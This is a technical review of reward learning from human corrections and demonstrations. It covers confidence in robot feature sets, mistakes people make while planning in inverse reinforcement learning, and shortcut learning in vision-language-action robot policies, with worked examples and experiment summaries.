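Here k is the dimension of the push, which is 7 for an arm with seven joints, and λ measures how much people mind effort. Suppose λ is 1, the robot models only its height above the table, and a push has only a downward and a sideways part. Someone pushes with a squared effort of 25, of which 24 is downward and 1 is sideways. The smallest push with the same effect on height has a squared effort of 24, so β̂ = 7/(2 × 1) = 3.5. If instead 9 of the 25 is downward and 16 is sideways, β̂ = 7/(2 × 16) ≈ 0.22. The second push also lowers the arm, but so inefficiently that the person probably wasn't trying to change its height.

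The formula uses the difference between the two efforts rather than their ratio, so β̂ depends on how hard the person pushes. If the person in the second case pushed in the same direction but ten times more gently, both squared efforts would shrink by a factor of 100 and β̂ would rise to about 22. As a result, a light push in the wrong direction would seem better explained than a firm push in nearly the right direction.

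The absolute size of β̂ means little, so the researchers calibrated it on real pushes. They asked 12 more people to correct one named feature each time, and computed β̂ as if the robot did or did not have that feature. The estimates were significantly higher when it did. When it did not, the pushes still changed its other features noticeably, so the robot would have learned something false from them under the standard update. With this calibration, the robot can turn a new β̂ into a probability that its features explain the push and scale the update to match, from almost no change in the weights when the probability is near zero to the full change when it is near one.

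The researchers then compared this method with the standard update in a study with another 12 people. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in two others it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants saw the desired path beforehand so that they would all teach the same preference.

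When the robot lacked the feature, estimating β brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the desired path, as measured by the features (p = 0.001), and its weights moved less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the two methods, so the extra caution did not noticeably slow legitimate learning. In a questionnaire, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot higher on completing the task or on understanding what they wanted. These ratings fit what the method does, which is to stop a robot with no concept of cup angle from drawing false conclusions about height, without teaching it to hold the cup upright.

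Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that low confidence may result from a wrong model of the person rather than a wrong list of features. Someone who pushes sideways because she can't reach over the arm would get a low β̂ even if she cared only about height.

### Missing features and badly learned ones

A robot that ignores what it can't explain never acquires the missing concept. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the robot instead responds to a low β̂ by asking for a new feature. To teach one, the person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above a laptop, to a place where it is weak. She doesn't have to assign scores, because a neural network learns the feature from the order of the points along the path. A path of 31 points, the average in the experiments, yields 465 pairs in which the earlier point should score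 higher. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero and then goes back to the push it could not explain.

When an expert taught the robot one missing feature in this way, it learned rewards closer to the true ones than a network trained directly on demonstrations did. When novices taught all the features from scratch in a simulator, the method did not reliably outperform the same kind of network, but that network had learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm.

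Adding a new feature is the wrong remedy, however, if the robot already has the concept but learned it badly. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an arm whose laptop feature was trained with the laptop in only one spot. The feature's inputs are the positions of the arm and every object in the scene, with no indication of which object matters. When someone moves the laptop, the feature may still penalise the laptop's old position. The owner pushes the arm away from the new position, β̂ is low, and the robot asks for a feature it already has. If this happens often, the list of features keeps growing and spurious correlations become more likely.

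To tell the two faults apart, the robot shifts the planned and corrected paths back by the distance the laptop has moved, as if the laptop were still in its old place, and recalculates its confidence for each feature. In the paper's simulated example, which had a laptop and a vase, both features were zero on the real paths before and after the push, so neither could explain the push. On the shifted paths, the laptop feature fell from 20.13 to 18.6. The smallest push that would have had this effect was the same as the real one, so the denominator of the confidence formula approached zero and the confidence became very large. The vase feature was still zero on both shifted paths, so the smallest push that could account for it was no push at all. For a push with a squared effort of 25, that gave a confidence of 7/50 = 0.14. The robot concluded that the laptop feature should move with the laptop.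 If every feature had scored low, it would have concluded that one was missing and asked the person to teach it.

This evidence is much more limited than the evidence for the 2020 method, consisting of a worked example in simulation with two objects and two features. The diagnosis also assumes that people correct one feature at a time, but Bobu and colleagues found that people tend to change several by accident. A coincidence could also make the diagnosis wrong. If the owner sits down beside the laptop's new position and pushes the arm away from herself, the shifted laptop feature may explain her push very well. The robot would then repair its laptop feature and still have no concept of her body.

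### Why a richer hypothesis space can hide the problem

Bobu and colleagues concede that the obvious remedy, giving the robot more features from the start, makes mismatch harder to notice, because a more expressive hypothesis space is more likely to contain something that fits by accident. Suppose each irrelevant feature independently has a 10% chance of matching a given demonstration. The chance that at least one matches is 27% with three such features and over 99% with 50, so the robot with 50 will almost always find a confident explanation, whether or not it is correct.

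Varied demonstrations restore the signal that the right preference is absent from the hypothesis space. If the room changes enough between demonstrations to make the coincidences independent, each irrelevant feature has only a 0.1% chance of matching three in a row, and the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is about 5%. If the room stayed the same, that chance would remain close to 99%. A richer hypothesis space therefore needs more varied data, both to learn the right preference and to detect when it is absent. Providing that variety demands a lot of effort from the user, and the demand grows with large neural policies, some of which have learned to follow the camera angle.

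Bobu and Peng describe a different method for neural networks, which is to train several identical ones and treat disagreement between them as a sign of misalignment. It has a similar weakness, since networks trained on demonstrations from the same unvaried room can all learn to rely on the laptop and therefore agree.

The reason to estimate confidence anyway is that however many features the designers add, some user will care about something else, and the robot will need a way to notice. More recently, *Robots That Know What to Ask* refined the estimate by giving each feature its own β, and Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use the resulting diagnosis to choose which questions to ask. The newer method also works only with features the robot already has.

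One way to get more varied evidence is to let people correct the scene instead of the robot. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a method in which the arm repeats the same motion while the person moves objects around until the motion is acceptable. Because the motion stays fixed, only the moved object can explain the edit. The researchers tested this with a cup standing next to a laptop, where only the laptop mattered. From examples of moving the arm away, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. From examples of moving the laptop away, one model learned something close to the correct feature, two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method failed to connect the feature with the laptop. The researchers generated all the examples themselves, so the test does not show whether ordinary users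 would make such informative edits.

Moving the laptop would also have exposed the error in the coffee experiment, because people protecting their bodies would have had no reason to change their paths. But it would not have given the robot the concept of the user's body that it needed. The model that succeeded in the test by Ngui and colleagues starts from a list of the objects in the scene, with their positions and types. If the person is not on that list, the robot's description of the scene will stay the same even if she moves her chair to the other side of the table.

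## A demonstrator who does not notice the shortcut

A learner can have every concept it needs and still misread a person who has fewer. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman called Alice who is walking through a city to get coffee. She would much rather go to a family bakery than to a fast-food restaurant, where she has to queue and pay too much. But the bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. Some are unlocked and she could cut through them, but she doesn't realise this, so she settles for fast food.

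Suppose a robot watching her has a map that marks the unlocked buildings as passable. It sees her ignore an open route to the bakery and, using standard IRL, concludes that she prefers fast food. It gets her preference backwards because it assumes that she plans with the same map. This robot doesn't lack features, and it could make this mistake even with a teaching risk of zero.

### How people simplify a task

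Alice presumably knows that buildings have doors, but she left them out of her construal, the simplified picture she planned with. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) treats a construal as a choice about what to think about. In its model, a task contains many cause-effect relationships, such as walking into a couch and being stopped by it, or pulling a coffee table and moving it. A construal c is a subset of these relationships. The person works out the best plan π_c for the simplified task and then carries it out in the real world, where the effects she left out still happen. Someone who considers the table but not the couch may pull the table towards herself and fall over the couch.

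The value of a construal is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|.

U(π_c) is how well the plan works in the real world, and |c| is the number of relationships she has to keep in mind. An ideal planner chooses the construal with the highest value, so she leaves out any detail that would improve her plan too little to justify the effort. Ho and colleagues call this value-guided construal.

They tested the model on people moving a dot through mazes, with the whole maze in view. In the first experiment, 161 people completed 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The ratings were generally higher for obstacles that the model predicted a planner would include. Another experiment used mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best path but important for choosing it. Afterwards, 78 people saw pairs of obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze.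 The model predicted their accuracy and confidence. In a statistical analysis that also included ten rival predictors, removing the model's predictions worsened the fit more than removing any rival.

However, the model does not easily explain why Alice misses the door. Suppose the bakery is worth 10 to her, fast food is worth 4, and keeping an unlocked building in mind subtracts 1. The construal with the building is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and the one without it is worth 4, so an ideal planner would notice the door.

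In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) explain why real people might miss a shortcut. They add a second cost, for switching from one kind of simplification to another. In two online studies, with 377 and 294 adults, people navigated mazes containing blocks with notches in them. Ho explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that the notches were of little use at first but became shortcuts in later mazes. People learned to ignore the notches and tended to keep treating the blocks as solid when the notches would have helped. If Alice's switching cost is more than 5, she too will keep walking around the buildings.

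### Inferring what she wants and what she notices

Let T be the true dynamics of the city, meaning where each move leads from each place. A learner watches a path ζ, made up of states s_t and actions a_t. Standard IRL scores a reward function R by

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(R) · ∏ π_{R,T}(a_t | s_t).

The product runs over all the steps in the path. Each factor is the probability of Alice's step if she were a noisily rational planner who wanted R and knew T. Rane and colleagues replace T with a second unknown, T̃, the dynamics that she plans with:

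P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(R, T̃) · ∏ π_{R,T̃}(a_t | s_t).

The learner now scores pairs of a reward function R and a construal. For each R, it adds up the scores of all the pairs that contain it to infer what the demonstrator wants.

Suppose the robot follows Alice for three days, each in a different neighbourhood with its own bakery and fast-food restaurant. On Monday both are on the street, and she goes to the bakery. On Tuesday and Wednesday the bakery is in a courtyard, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Assume that when she thinks she can reach both, she picks her favourite 95% of the time, and that when she thinks she can reach only one, she goes there.

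| Alice prefers | Notices unlocked doors | Monday | Tuesday and Wednesday | All three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 | 1 × 1 | 0.95 |
| Fast food | No | 0.05 | 1 × 1 | 0.05 |

Standard IRL uses only the first two rows and gives odds of 19 to 1 in favour of fast food. A joint learner that starts with equal probability on all four rows gives odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the bakery.

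The joint learner's conclusion depends on both its prior and Monday's trip. If its prior probability that Alice overlooks the doors is below about 4.5%, fast food comes out ahead again. Without Monday's trip, the last two rows both have a probability of 1, so the possibility that she overlooks the doors gives no information about her taste in coffee. The learner would then favour fast food by almost 2 to 1.

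### How much the mistake can cost

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the harm from ignoring construals:

|v_joint − v_IRL| ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T(· | s, a) − T̃(· | s, a)‖₁.

The left-hand side is the difference in true score between a learner that infers the construal and one that doesn't. On the right, γ is the discount factor and R_max is the largest reward or penalty for a single step. The last factor is the transition mismatch. For each place and move, it adds up the differences between the true and imagined probabilities of ending up in each possible place, then takes the largest total. If Alice walked into an unlocked building, she would end up inside, but she imagines that she would stay on the street. The probabilities for those two places each differ by 1, so overlooking a single door is enough to produce a mismatch of 2, the maximum.

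With a mismatch of 2, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 0.9/0.01 × 2 = 180. But the discounted rewards of any policy add up to between −10 and 10, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Two policies can never differ by more than 20, so the bound is uninformative. At this mismatch, it is informative only if γ is below 0.5, which would describe a walker who gives little weight to rewards more than a few steps away.

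The bound comes from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, who support it with an example in which the loss grows in proportion to the mismatch. At a mismatch of 2, every action in the expert's world leads to a state that gives a reward of −1 at every step from then on. In the learner's world, one action leads instead to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step. A learner that matches the states the expert visits still goes to the state with the reward of −1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its total discounted reward is −9 instead of 9, a loss of 18.

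So a learner's loss can come close to the maximum possible, although that is still only a tenth of the bound. The expert in this example also acts in a different world from the learner, like a driver who demonstrates in another car, whereas Alice acts in the robot's own city and only plans with a different model of it. Evidence that her kind of oversight misleads a learner in practice has to come from simulations.

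### Mazes with notches

For these simulations, Rane and colleagues adapted the notch mazes. Each maze had a pink goal, a yellow goal, and three-by-three blocks of squares, in which dark squares were walls and light squares were notches that a walker could pass through. The four simulated demonstrators preferred either pink or yellow, and either understood the notches or treated every block as solid. Each walked through three mazes.

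The hard case was the demonstrator who preferred pink but did not notice the notches. She could reach the pink goal without using notches in only one of the three mazes, so she went to the yellow goal in the other two. The learner that inferred only rewards confidently concluded that she preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred that she preferred pink. When the demonstrators understood the notches, the two learners did about equally well.

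The joint learner had an easy choice, however, because the notches were hard-coded as the only thing a demonstrator might overlook, and one of its two construals was always correct. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that such a list would not be enough.

They then showed 100 people replays of the same demonstrators' paths and asked two true-or-false questions about each demonstrator: whether she realised that she could walk through notches, and whether she preferred pink to yellow. In the hard scenario, 70% got her preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in each of the other three.

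People's judgements of preference correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's (p = 0.03) and at 0.76 with the reward-only learner's (p = 0.24). Only the first correlation was statistically significant. But both are based on only four scenarios, and much of the difference between them probably comes from the hard scenario, where the two learners clearly disagreed.

The instructions also told participants that notches can be hard to see, and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to them. This gave participants the hypothesis that the reward-only learner lacked, though 30% still misjudged the hard case. The study is good evidence that people can reason about an oversight once someone has suggested it, but it doesn't show how often they would think of it themselves.

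### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The joint method assumes that Alice plans sensibly apart from what she overlooks. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on such assumptions. They define a planner p as anything that turns a reward function into a policy, so a person's planner includes all of their biases and blind spots. The learner sees only the policy π and must find a planner p and a reward function R for which p(R) = π.

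Any reward function is compatible with π, because some planner turns it into π. Alice may love the bakery and overlook the doors. She may want nothing and walk her route out of habit, or she may want only to take exactly the steps she takes. She may even hate the bakery and reliably pursue the opposite of what she wants. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, so for every explanation, another with the opposite preferences fits equally well.

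Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program, so the twin is about as simple as the original. Some absurd explanations are also about as short as an explanation can be. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce Alice's behaviour, and "she wants to do exactly what she does" contains little else. A sensible explanation must also specify which doors she overlooks and when.

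The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture. The evidence offered for it is that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. The conjecture seems plausible to me, and the argument from twins doesn't depend on it.

More data would not help either. A learner can usually narrow down the reward functions that fit a rational person's behaviour by watching her in other environments, but the perverse Alice who hates the bakery would behave just like the real one in every city.

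Even if the learner rules out perverse planners, it may not be able to separate what a person wants from what she believes. Someone who walks across a frozen pond may badly want to reach the other side, or may just be too optimistic about the ice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the number of unknowns with the number of facts that can be learned from behaviour. In a city with 10 places and four possible moves from each, a complete record of a person's habits contains 30 independent numbers. By their count, her rewards, her beliefs about where each move leads and her discount factor contain 431. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, meet the same problem when they estimate rewards and beliefs together.

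### What people assume about each other

Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and which people did not learn from observation alone. These assumptions cover what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A machine with the same assumptions could draw the same conclusions.

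Some assumptions of this kind fix one of the two unknowns, beliefs or preferences. Economists often assume that people's beliefs are accurate, so that any odd behaviour must reflect their preferences. Standard IRL makes the same assumption, which is why it goes wrong with Alice. When the preferences are obvious, we can assume those instead and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game, and used their choice of serve to infer how they thought each serve would affect their chances.

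Wei and colleagues use a softer assumption, a prior that favours beliefs consistent with the moves in the data. They report that it reduces the ambiguity "to some extent". This prior would help little in Alice's case, because it depends only on how well her beliefs fit the moves she has made. She has never tried a door, so nothing in the data counts against a belief that all the doors are locked.

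Value-guided construal gives a more specific prior, because it predicts which details a person will leave out. A robot could expect Alice to overlook a door she has rarely needed, but not the wall in front of her. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* extends the model to include where obstacles are and how they are arranged, which could make these predictions more precise.

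A learner could also get its assumptions about how people plan from examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes a method that trains on behaviour paired with known rewards, so nobody has to write those assumptions down. The method still requires knowing what the people in the training data wanted, and the people the system meets later must behave in the same way.

### Watching the same person in different situations

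Varied situations become useful once the learner has a reasonable model of planning. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can identify a person's rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. Monday's trip helped identify Alice's preference because Monday was the only day on which her two possible preferences predicted different choices even if she never noticed a door.

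Oversights can also lead to choices that a simple preference cannot reproduce. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice on a road with cones and parked cars. It then fitted a standard IRL model that was given the true rewards but could add a bonus for driving on ice. The best fit was noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also largely avoided one of two icy patches that the driver had crossed about equally often. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies, however, that a model with a separate reward for every possible move would have fitted perfectly.

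In another test, Banerjee and colleagues took the rewards as known and estimated what 1,000 simulated drivers tended to notice, using 125 drives per driver across 25 road layouts. They recovered the drivers' biases about ice and cones more accurately than those about parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that even drivers biased against noticing parked cars usually took them into account, so the bias rarely affected their driving. The method also worked in a realistic simulator with traffic scenes from real roads, where it needed about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver. However, all the drivers whose biases it estimated were simulated, and Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and attention together to future work.

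Most of these methods also ignore that people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumes that their policy is fixed. Suppose that on Thursday Alice sees someone walk out of one of the buildings and starts cutting through it to the bakery. A learner that assumes a fixed policy has to average her old and new habits or treat the change as noise. If the learner instead allows for discoveries, the change is strong evidence that she wanted the bakery all along, since someone who preferred fast food would have had no reason to change her route. The robot could also tell her about the door before Thursday and see where she goes.

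## Robot policies that follow the camera angle instead of the instruction

Alice's robot had to work out what she wanted and what she had noticed. A robot trained by imitation learning skips both steps and predicts the demonstrator's next action directly from its own inputs. It can still fail if a feature of those inputs predicts the right action in the demonstrations but is irrelevant to the task. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut, which is different from the shortcuts through unlocked buildings in Alice's example.

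### Braking because the brake light is on

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two neural networks that learn to drive by copying a person. The first network's input shows the road and the dashboard, while the second's shows only the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, it doesn't brake, because the light comes on only after braking starts. The second network drives well despite having less information.

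The researchers produced the same effect in five simulated control tasks and video games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, they displayed that action as a symbol in the corner of the screen. A network given this symbol predicted the expert's moves in held-out demonstrations more accurately than one without it, but scored worse when it played. They also cite a driving experiment in which a network given the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better but had nearly twice as many collisions. Testing a policy on held-out demonstrations can't reveal this kind of error because the shortcut works there too.

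The remedy was to train one network that could act with any subset of its inputs hidden, try different subsets in the environment, and keep those that scored best. Pong's 30 input variables have more than a billion subsets, so the method estimates a separate value for each variable instead of testing every subset. On two simpler tasks, it found the true causes of the expert's actions after tens of attempts. The method requires letting a badly trained policy act, which is harmless in Pong but dangerous in a car.

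Later researchers found many more cases, such as driving policies that learn to expect a stopped car to stay stopped. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses only policies that repeat their previous action, without letting them act during training. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), most cases have needed their own fix, and none of these fixes has been shown to work on another case. Some researchers reject the causal explanation and blame feedback, in which a policy's own actions lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover.

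### A spoon, a towel and a can of coke

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's next movements. Developers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on many images and texts, and train it further on robot demonstrations. This network, called the backbone, either produces the movements itself or passes its internal representations to a second network called an action expert. Developers hope the robot will be able to use what the backbone has already learned about objects such as spoons and towels.

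In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three general-purpose robot policies in a simulator. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead. The training data contained both tasks, but they came from separate datasets.

The researchers then created a simpler version of the problem on a real arm. They fine-tuned π₀, a widely used VLA, on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed by the left camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on the plate, filmed by the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They then swapped the cameras, so a robot told to put the snack bag on the plate saw the table from the left. It carried out the instruction in only 20% of trials. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly performed the task filmed from that camera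 angle in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 otherwise. The average score, which the researchers call the degree of shortcut learning, was 0.6.

### Why pooled datasets produce shortcuts

The three policies in the spoon test were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million demonstrations from many laboratories. Xing and colleagues analysed 27 of its datasets and found that only 165 of 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one. Most had fewer than ten tasks, and their scenes and camera angles varied little. The look of a room therefore indicates which dataset a demonstration came from, which narrows down the possible tasks.

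Their formula measures the strength of this link for two equally large datasets that have no tasks or viewpoints in common. Let u be the task and v the viewpoint, and suppose that the two are independent within each dataset. Then

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4).

The entropy H measures, in bits, how uncertain a quantity is. A choice between two equally likely tasks has an entropy of one bit, and a choice among four has an entropy of two bits. The mutual information I is the number of bits of information about the task that knowing the viewpoint provides. C is the sum of four entropies, one for the tasks and one for the viewpoints in each of the two datasets.

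If each laboratory films one task from one angle, all four entropies are zero, so C = 0 and the link is at its maximum of 1. If each films four equally common tasks from four equally common angles, each entropy is 2 bits, so C = 8 and the link falls to 4/12, or one third.

In both cases, the viewpoint provides one bit of information: which laboratory made the film. In the first case, that is enough for the robot to identify the task. In the second, there are eight tasks, which take three bits to tell apart, so the viewpoint only narrows them down to four. With variety within each dataset, the viewpoint still indicates the laboratory but is not enough to identify the task.

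A short derivation in *APT* (2026) explains why training doesn't correct the error. Let ℓ be the instruction, v now everything the camera shows, and a the action. The most that a policy can gain in training by reading the instruction is

H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. When each laboratory films only one task, that uncertainty is zero, and a policy that ignores language can do as well in training as one that understands it. Such a policy can also do well on standard tests if the test scenes resemble the training scenes. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), VLAs kept much of their performance even when they received no instruction.

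### Better demonstrations

Xing and colleagues tested their account on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to move a bowl from one of several starting positions to a red plate. In training, one group of positions appeared only from one range of camera angles, and another group only from a second range. For testing, they swapped the ranges. When the ranges were narrow or far apart, the policies relied entirely on the camera angle and never succeeded. As they widened the ranges or moved them closer together, the policies first stopped performing the wrong task and only later began to succeed at the right one.

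More bowl positions per group also helped the two policies that received instructions, but not a third that received only images. Adding viewpoints did harm when it also strengthened the correlation between viewpoint and task. When every task got its own viewpoint, raising the number of viewpoints from two to ten, one VLA's success on swapped combinations fell to zero.

On the real arm, they tried two ways of breaking the link between camera and task. The first added demonstrations of a third task, putting paper in a basket, filmed by both cameras. The second used an image-generating model to show each original demonstration from the other camera's position.

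| Training data | Degree of shortcut learning | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third task filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The result from adding a third task is more informative, because the new demonstrations still didn't show the snack bag from the left. But each camera now showed two tasks, so the view no longer determined which one to perform. If the third task makes up half of each camera's demonstrations, the link between viewpoint and task falls from 1 to 0.4. The test had only ten trials per condition.

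Xing and colleagues also give an upper limit on the link between camera angle and task when datasets overlap, but it counts a task or angle as shared even if it is rare in one of the datasets. Suppose two laboratories film the same two tasks from the same two angles. The first uses task A in 90% of its films and angle 1 in 90%, and the second uses task B and angle 2 equally often. The upper limit is zero, but in the pooled data the angle still predicts the task 82% of the time.

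*CUPID* (2025) describes a real task in which a lopsided overlap of this kind caused failures. A robot had to take a book from a shelf by pulling it horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. The demonstrations included both motions equally often, but horizontal pulls occurred more often against a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and that book fell. The robot succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44%).

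The researchers let the trained robot make 25 attempts. For each action it took, they estimated how much each demonstration had raised or lowered the probability of that action, and weighted the result by whether the attempt succeeded. The demonstrations most responsible for failures were horizontal pulls against a white background. After the researchers used these scores to remove half of the demonstrations, the two motions were better balanced across backgrounds, and success rose to 84%. A rival method that compared successful and failed attempts identified the stacked book as the problem instead of the background. Another, which favoured consistent demonstrations, kept the horizontal pulls and barely improved the success rate.

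Generated data can add the missing variety more easily, but too much of it can harm training. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) choose the ratio of real to generated video by measuring how coherent the mixture's features are before training begins. They report that this raised success in unfamiliar conditions by over 54%.

### The same demonstrations with different learners

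Better data helped so much that the data alone might explain these failures, without any difference in concepts. Even a person shown the tissue bag only from the left and the snack bag only from the right would have no proof that the camera is irrelevant. But if the data were the whole explanation, every learner trained on them should make the same mistake.

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) taught a two-armed robot to put a cup on the left or right target as instructed. In the demonstrations, a purple cup always went left and a green one right, and a blue towel lay in the background whenever the cup was purple. The researchers then tested the robot with these pairings swapped. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, successfully followed the instruction in 47.5% of swapped trials and followed the visual cues instead in 27.5%. A version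 with an older backbone followed the visual cues in every trial. The researchers trained each model only once for this test, but simulations with three training runs per model also showed large differences between models.

Earlier training of the action expert also mattered. In a simulator called RoboTwin, the robot had to put a cube on a blue mat to the left or a red mat to the right, and the background was brown for one task and white for the other. SmolVLA never took the background shortcut when its action expert had already trained on other robot tasks, but always took it when the action expert had no earlier training. The backbone's size and general ability were poor predictors of whether a VLA took the shortcut. The backbone with the best scores on general vision and language tests produced a VLA that often took it.

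SmolVLA succeeded in only 5% of the swapped RoboTwin trials. It mostly failed in some way other than taking the shortcut, so that test doesn't show that it understood the instruction. The cup experiment is better evidence because SmolVLA often did what it was told.

Gerigk and colleagues also compared the models' internal states. Let h(x) be a model's state just before it produces an action in a swapped situation x. Let c_task be its average state in training for the instructed task, and c_cue its average state for the task that usually goes with the current view. The action margin is

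m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

If the two averages are 10 units apart and the current state is 8 units from the first and 2 from the second, the margin is 0.6, so the model is closer to performing the wrong task. Across 21 combinations of model and camera setup, those with higher margins took the shortcut more often (rank correlation 0.83).

The researchers then blocked information from the image or the instruction at individual layers of three models. In the early layers, the image moved the internal state towards the wrong task in all three. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to move it back, but in the models more prone to shortcuts this correction was weak or reversed. All three models therefore registered the cue but differed in how strongly it influenced them.

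Xing and colleagues point out that when a simple linear policy starts training, the weight on each feature grows in proportion to that feature's covariance with the right action. If two features predict the action equally well but one varies over three times the range, the weight on that feature initially grows three times as fast. In Open X-Embodiment, the datasets differ more in their images than in their instructions, so policies initially learn visual shortcuts faster. But these differences depend on the network that encodes the images and instructions, so a different network could favour a different feature on the same data.

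### Finding the object and reaching elsewhere

A policy can even represent the right thing and act on something else. *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), reports tests of six VLAs in LIBERO scenes. When the researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another, five policies went almost exclusively to where the requested one had been during training. The sixth, π₀.₅, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts.

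The researchers then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, to find out what guided the policies. Three policies, including SmolVLA, still went to the location for the scene's original task. So SmolVLA resists the camera and background shortcuts, but not all visual cues. The other three, π₀, π₀.₅ and a variant of π₀, had learned to treat an object's name as the name of a location. They mostly went to where the requested object had been in training, even though it was now somewhere else.

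Inside π₀.₅, however, the parts of the network that process the object's name attended to the object's new position 6.4 times as strongly as to the image on average. In π₀, the same parts gave that position no special attention. The difference existed before the researchers fine-tuned the two models on the same LIBERO demonstrations, so those demonstrations did not cause it.

Instructions can affect π₀.₅'s movements by two routes, one through the image, where the network locates the named object, and one directly from the words to the action. Under a stricter count that excluded possible lucky hits, the unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. When the object stayed in its usual place, the model without the direct route still reached it in 199 of 200 attempts. The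 conflict between the routes is normally hidden because they agree.

The same wrong movement can have different causes. π₀ appears to have lost its backbone's ability to locate a named object in a new place, although attention is only indirect evidence of this. π₀.₅ has that ability, but a learned habit usually overrides it. Similarly, the children and adults in Xu and Tenenbaum's study may have had the same categories but different defaults. The demonstrations do fit more than one explanation, so the objection about bad data is correct on that point. The learner's representation then determines which explanation it adopts, just as entrenchment determines the choice between "green" and "grue".

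### Changing what the policy represents

Several methods from 2026 therefore change the learner, sometimes along with its demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct route while π₀.₅ was running, with no further training. In a larger test with moved objects, the model's success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. *LangForce* (2026) describes a training method that compares the policy with one that sees only images, and rewards actions that reflect the instruction. This method improved results in ambiguous and unfamiliar scenes.

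Gerigk and colleagues' method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the visual features alone. The visual part of the VLA is trained to make the classifier fail, while the policy learns from the demonstrations as usual. In the hardest LIBERO test, this raised π₀'s success with swapped viewpoints from 0% to 48% and cut its rate of shortcuts from 99% to 0%, while success on the original combinations barely fell. On the real robot with the purple cup and blue towel, SmolVLA's success rose from 47.5% to 92.5%, and the version with the older backbone improved from 0% to 100%.

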